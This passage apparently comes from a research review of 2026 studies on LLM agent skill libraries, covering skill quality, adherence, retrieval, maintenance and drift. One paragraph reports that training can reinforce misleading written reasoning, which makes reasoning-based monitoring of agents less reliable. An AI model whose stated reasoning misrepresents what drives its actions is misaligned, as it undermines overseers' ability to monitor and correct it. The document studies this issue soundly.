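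Text skills are often incomplete. *How Agent Skills Evolve* (2026) studied skills on GitHub and found that 28.9 percent didn't specify when to use the skill and 7.5 percent didn't describe what it does. Wen (2026), in *Toward User Comprehension Supports for LLM Agent Skill Specifications*, searched 878 cybersecurity skills for signs of four kinds of information: how the skill works, what it produces, what it doesn't cover, and an example of its use. Only 19.0 percent seemed to include an example, and only 2.3 percent had all four. Wen looked more closely at six skills and found that without an example, a person usually had to read the helper code to learn what to type or what output to expect. The search examined only the skills' text and did not test readers.

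### Whether agents follow their skills

*Skill-Use* scores agents on whether they open the right skill and how well they then follow it. Across eight models, two harnesses and 177 tasks, the best combination of model and harness scored 0.613. Some agents failed to open the skill, and others opened it but didn't follow the procedure. The two problems occurred independently, so a log entry showing that an agent opened a skill is weak evidence that the agent followed it.

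Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility*, compared agents' actions with the recommendations in their skills. They ran the 87 SkillsBench tasks with three models in three harnesses, three times with the curated skills and three times without. Their prompts explicitly asked the agent to consult its skills, unlike those in the original SkillsBench tests. The skills raised the average success rate in all nine combinations of model and harness, by 4.6 to 19.5 percentage points.

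On 32 of the tasks, the same skills helped some combinations and hurt others. Some of these mixed results are probably due to chance. If an agent solves a task half the time with or without skills, three attempts under each condition will give different success rates about 69 percent of the time. Among nine such combinations, at least one gain and one loss would appear about 95 percent of the time. Most agents don't solve a task exactly half the time, so chance will produce mixed results less often than that, but the count of 32 probably still overstates how often skills have opposite effects.

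The records of individual attempts are more informative. One task was to schedule exams by any suitable method. The skills recommended integer programming, an exact but demanding technique. Without the skills, DeepSeek-V4-Flash in Codex solved the task in all three attempts, at least once with a simpler search that keeps improving a rough schedule. With the skills, it ran out of time in all three. In one, it made a mistake in the integer program, corrected it, and then spent the remaining time debugging the search.

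GPT-5.5 had the same skills in the same harness and succeeded every time. In one attempt its integer program also stopped early, but the model switched to a simpler method, kept a valid schedule and checked the final files. Someone who read only the skill would have expected both models to use integer programming and couldn't have known which would abandon it in time.

Agents also add steps that a skill leaves out. For a task about cleaning laboratory data, the top result of a relevance search was a skill for converting medical units. That skill requires the user to know the original units, so the agent had to identify them itself. It also had to remove incomplete records. A lower-ranked skill covered both steps. Cheng and colleagues had a model score the top five skills for each task by how many of the required operations they supported, then used the scores to pick one. This raised the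 success rate by 4.3 to 5.8 percentage points over picking the most relevant skill, or three or four more successes in 69 attempts for each combination of model and harness. They designed the method after studying the same tasks.

They give examples of agents following recommended steps, skipping them and adding others, but didn't count how often each happened overall.

An agent's work is easier to check when the agent saves its intermediate results. Cheng and colleagues tested this practice on 41 tasks with at least three skills each, using written plans that specified which file each skill should pass to the next. These plans raised success by 6.5, 11.4 and 6.5 points in the three combinations tested, compared with having the same skills and no plan. Specifying only the order of the skills added 0.8, 8.1 and 0.8 points.

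In one task, the agent had to extract dates and totals from photographed receipts and put them in a spreadsheet. GPT-5.5 failed every attempt until the plan required it to save the text it had read from each photo. It then succeeded in all three attempts. In one of them, it compared the extracted values with the saved text, corrected them and rebuilt the spreadsheet. People wrote these plans, so the gains include the benefit of human planning.

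### Skills that can overrule the model

An agent can't ignore a skill that runs as part of the program around it. Liu, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLM Agents with Skill Programs*, turned advice into such skills in a system called HASP. Each skill has one function that decides when to intervene and another that replaces the model's next action or adds a warning to its prompt. A skill against answering before reading any sources might look like this, in simplified form with invented variable names:

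```python
def should_activate(state, action):
    return action.type == "FINAL" and state.pages_read == 0

def intervene(state, action):
    return Action("SEARCH", query=state.question)
```

At each step the model proposes an action. HASP retrieves the skills that may apply, runs their first functions, and carries out any intervention before the action takes effect. The log records the model's original proposal, the skill that intervened and the replacement. Anyone who reads this skill can predict that if the model tries to answer before reading anything, HASP will replace the answer with a search, but not how the model will interpret the search results.

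The table shows average scores in percent with Qwen2.5-7B. The teacher is a second model that only chooses between skills when several might apply. The weights have changed in the last two rows.

| Agent | Web search | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, no skills | 31.2 | 34.2 | 54.5 |
| Skills as text in the prompt | 20.5 | 32.8 | 61.2 |
| Skills as programs | 51.0 | 35.9 | 63.4 |
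| Skills as programs, with teacher | 56.2 | 38.8 | 68.7 |
| Trained with skill programs | 60.3 | 45.4 | 69.9 |
| Best reinforcement learning baseline without them | 53.2 | 51.5 | 69.8 |

On web search, skills written as programs that could intervene in the agent's actions scored 30.5 points more than skills written as text. Extra computing doesn't explain their advantage over the agent alone, because it used fewer tokens per question with the programs (20,000) than without skills (23,600). Most interventions that changed an action corrected a common mistake by making the agent search again when it was about to answer too early.

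Mathematics has fewer mistakes of this kind, and the programs alone raised the plain agent's score there by only 1.7 points. Even after training, HASP was still 6.1 points behind AgentFlow, a reinforcement learning method. Liu, Ming and colleagues acknowledge that their programs mainly help a model apply strategies it already has, and that reinforcement learning may be better at finding new ones.

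Reading these programs also doesn't show how useful they are. A skill that stops premature answers raised the share of exactly correct answers by 11.1 points, while a similar skill that stops answers given without reading raised it by 0.4. Adding new programs without checking them lowered the trained agent's web-search score from 59.3 percent with a fixed library to 36.3 percent. Running each new program and having a teacher review it brought the score to 60.3 percent.

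### Whole policies as programs

If the entire policy is a short program, reading it can be enough to predict the next action. Verma and colleagues tested this with a car-racing simulator in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2018). They trained a neural network with deep reinforcement learning, then searched for a program that drove similarly. The program used formulas and if-then rules to calculate steering and acceleration from the car's sensor readings, so a person with the same readings could work out what it would do.

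The program was slower than the network on the training tracks, but it could complete laps on unfamiliar tracks where the network crashed. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (2025) weakened the case that readable programs generalise better. It reported that neural policies could generalise as well after simple changes to their training, such as rewards that allowed slower, safer driving. The original comparison had therefore not separated the effect of using a program from that of driving cautiously.

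LLM skill libraries rarely offer this kind of predictability. A driving program determines every action, whereas a text skill is one of many influences on a large network. HASP's programs come closer, but only when they intervene.

### Reading a trained model's reasoning

An agent trained end to end can also be partly readable, because most LLM agents write out their reasoning before they act. A shopping agent might write that a pair of shoes is over budget and then return to the search results. This reasoning can explain an action better than a skill written before the task began, because it refers to the current situation.

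The written reasoning may not match what determines the action, though. Because GRPO credits whole attempts, it can reinforce a misleading explanation along with a good action. In September 2026, OpenAI stated that written reasoning had become a less reliable guide to behaviour in GPT-6 Astra. A developer who uses written reasoning to monitor an agent therefore has to recheck its reliability for each new model. This also applies to agents with skill libraries, because their written reasoning comes from the same kind of model.

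### Studies with human readers

*SkillLens* (Yan, Lian et al., 2026), a study of a repair tool, comes closest to testing human readers. The study gave 20 people a web-search skill that had gone through eight versions, with results on 100 questions. Each person had 40 minutes to choose a change in performance, look for its cause, revise the skill, run it and decide whether to keep the revision. Ten used the SkillLens tool, which links scores to the changes between versions and to records of individual runs. The other ten had the same initial records in plain tables and a chat-based assistant.

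Nine people in each group finished. The median time was 26 minutes with SkillLens and 32 without. Two coders graded the evidence for each person's explanation, and seven SkillLens users received the top grade, compared with six in the other group. Seven SkillLens users were highly confident that the evidence supported their explanation, but nobody in the other group was. The groups are small, but this suggests that an easy-to-read record can make people more confident without making their explanations much better.

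SkillLens users also checked whether their revision had affected other questions before they kept it. Several people in the other group kept a revision after it fixed only the question they were looking at or a few similar ones. Yan and colleagues don't claim that SkillLens led to better final skills.

Nobody in the study had to predict what the agent would do. To test this directly, researchers could show people a skill and a new task, ask them to predict the agent's next action, and compare their predictions with those of people who saw only the task. A third group could see records of past attempts instead of the skill. If that group predicted better than the group shown the skill, a developer who wanted to understand an agent would do better to read its records than its library.

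### Finding skills in a large library

When a library holds a thousand skills, the agent's behaviour depends heavily on which few the retriever selects. An ordinary search by meaning can miss skills that the task description doesn't suggest. For example, given a request to analyse earthquake data, it can find a skill for analysing earthquakes but miss one for converting the data file, which the agent may also need.

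Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-of-Skills*, address this by linking skills whose outputs other skills need. The system first finds skills that resemble the task, then follows the links backwards to whatever those skills require. It does this by repeatedly updating a score for each skill:

new scores = α × (match with the task) + (1 − α) × (scores passed along the links)

Suppose only the analysis skill matches the task, and the converter supplies its input. Let α be 0.5, and let each skill pass its whole score to the other. The scores settle at 2/3 for the analysis skill and 1/3 for the converter, so the system may retrieve both. If scores passed only forwards, from the converter to the analysis skill, the converter's score would stay at 0.

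Liu, Li and colleagues tested this on SkillsBench with a library of 1,000 skills. Averaged over three models, the agents scored about 28.0 out of 100 with Graph-of-Skills, 23.2 with access to the whole library, and 17.1 with a search by meaning alone. Graph-of-Skills and the search by meaning returned at most eight skills. On ALFWorld, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 97.9 percent of tasks with Graph-of-Skills, 89.3 percent with the whole library, and 93.6 percent with the search by meaning. It used 27,000 tokens per task with Graph-of-Skills, compared with about 1.5 million with the whole library.

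Following the links only forwards lowered the score by 9.1 points, more than removing them altogether. In tests with libraries of 200 to 2,000 skills, the advantage of Graph-of-Skills appeared once the library contained more than a few hundred, so a developer with 50 skills may not need it. Each model ran only twice per condition, and with GPT-5.2 Codex on ALFWorld the two retrieval methods' results differed by only one task.

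The links also help a person see why the system retrieved a skill that seems unrelated to the task. But they can be wrong or incomplete. On one earthquake task, Graph-of-Skills found only some of the necessary skills and failed, while an agent with the whole library found them all and succeeded.

### Defects that build up

Libraries can accumulate duplicates, skills without checks and skills whose outputs no longer fit together. In *SkillOps*, Song, Pu and Zhao (2026) call this "skill technical debt", after the programmers' term for shortcuts that make later work harder. For each skill, their system records what must be true before it runs, what it does, what it produces, how to check the result and how it is known to fail. The entry for `craftWoodenPlanks`, the Voyager function with a bug, would include a check that the bot now has planks. This check could detect the bug when the function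 failed, but it wouldn't repair the code.

SkillOps looks for warning signs such as identical code, missing checks, frequent failures and mismatched inputs and outputs. It can then merge duplicates, repair or remove skills, add checks, or insert a converter between two skills. These rules need almost no LLM calls, but they can't detect advice that is well formed but wrong.

As a complete agent, SkillOps scored 79.5 percent on ALFWorld, 8.8 points more than the best agent it was compared with. That lead is poor evidence that maintenance helps, because SkillOps also has its own planner. The test also used 200 curated skills from SkillsBench, which were written for specialist technical work, not household tasks. These skills had no added defects, since Song and colleagues added faulty skills only to libraries of more than 229 skills.

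Giving the maintained library to other agents is a better test. Agents that retrieve skills by search scored 0.7 to 2.9 points higher with it. To succeed, though, an agent still had to write the same sequence of steps as a reference solution, so one that would have solved the task another way counted as failing.

### Outdated skills

A skill can become wrong without anyone editing it if the website or program it was written for changes. *SkillShift-Bench* (2026) measured this with web agents. Agent Skill Induction, which stores tested functions, completed 53.7 percent of tasks on the original websites, 41.8 percent after the sites changed, and 15.8 percent when the changes also affected how actions could be carried out. With changes of this kind, the average failure rate of skills across several methods rose from 9.8 to 27.6 percent. Some of the drop in completed tasks might have happened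 without a library, because a changed website can be harder for any agent.

*Experience Rot* (2026) tests the effect of stored experience more directly by keeping the content of an agent's experience fixed, changing the tools, and comparing the agent with newcomers that have no such experience. Many of the changes produce no error. For example, a tool may ignore a setting that no longer exists. Experienced agents failed on tasks where newcomers succeeded. An experienced agent may reuse what it remembers without checking how the tool works now, which a newcomer has to look up.

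Software projects have the same problem, since each new release can make some of their skills outdated. *Repo2Skill-Evo* (2026) tests whether agents can update such skills. According to *When the World Is the Test Suite*, it covers 1,158 skills from 57 projects and 105 version changes, each of which makes some skills outdated. The best of six agents scored 69.7 percent on a measure that penalises both missed and mistaken updates. Automatic updating can therefore help, but a person or a test still has to check the results.

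Regularly rewriting skills is risky too. In *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (2026), agents rewrote expert skills for 30 rounds without feedback on how well the skills worked. The rewrites lost specific procedures and facts, and the agents' performance fell. Restoring selected content recovered some of the lost performance, which shows that the missing content was at least partly responsible. *EvoGuard* (2026) also warns that a skill drifts if an agent accepts every rewrite. Keeping old versions makes it possible to restore lost content if someone notices that it is missing.

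### Editing a skill or retraining the model

Editing a skill is much faster than retraining a model. People in the SkillLens study typically needed about half an hour to investigate a problem, revise the skill and test it, while SkillRL's reinforcement learning took a full day. But retraining doesn't require anyone to know what the agent should do differently, as long as a program can score the results.

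Much of the work of editing a skill is checking for side effects. If someone changes the rule about units so that the agent answers "4.2 million dollars", the agent may also start adding units to answers that were correct without them. *Synapse* cites a study of three skill libraries in which tasks that got worse offset 59 percent of the gains from skills. It proposes using the connections between a skill's instructions to choose which tasks to recheck after a repair.

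Detecting small side effects takes many attempts. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop in success rate from 90 to 85 percent, at the usual 5 percent significance level, a developer needs about 680 attempts with each version of the skill. The total of 1,360 is about as many attempts as Zhu and colleagues' ALFWorld experiments used in 11 training steps. A developer who wants to know only whether the repaired skill helps can find out during ordinary training by using TrackRL's method of randomly withholding it.

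An edit can also have too little effect. *Evolving Together, Failing Apart* (2026) describes a test that changes an agent's skills while keeping the task and the weights fixed. Different versions of the test reword a skill, remove necessary steps, or replace the strategy with a wrong one. If people are to control an agent through its skills, rewording a skill should change the agent's behaviour little, while replacing the strategy should change it a lot. An agent that ignores its skills would pass the rewording test but fail the strategy test. The paper reports that agents become more fragile when their weights and skills develop together, because the policy adapts to the particular library it trains with.

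Editing a library also has little effect on an agent that barely depends on it, as with SAGE's agent on single tasks, but changing one skill in the weights is difficult too. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) studied small models with digit-processing skills stored in their weights. Of 72 trained versions of these skills, 70 would have passed if tested alone, but every pair interfered when the model had to use both in one call. Simple repairs made the combinations more accurate but largely erased the skill being repaired, whereas a developer who damages a skill in a text library can at least restore the old file.
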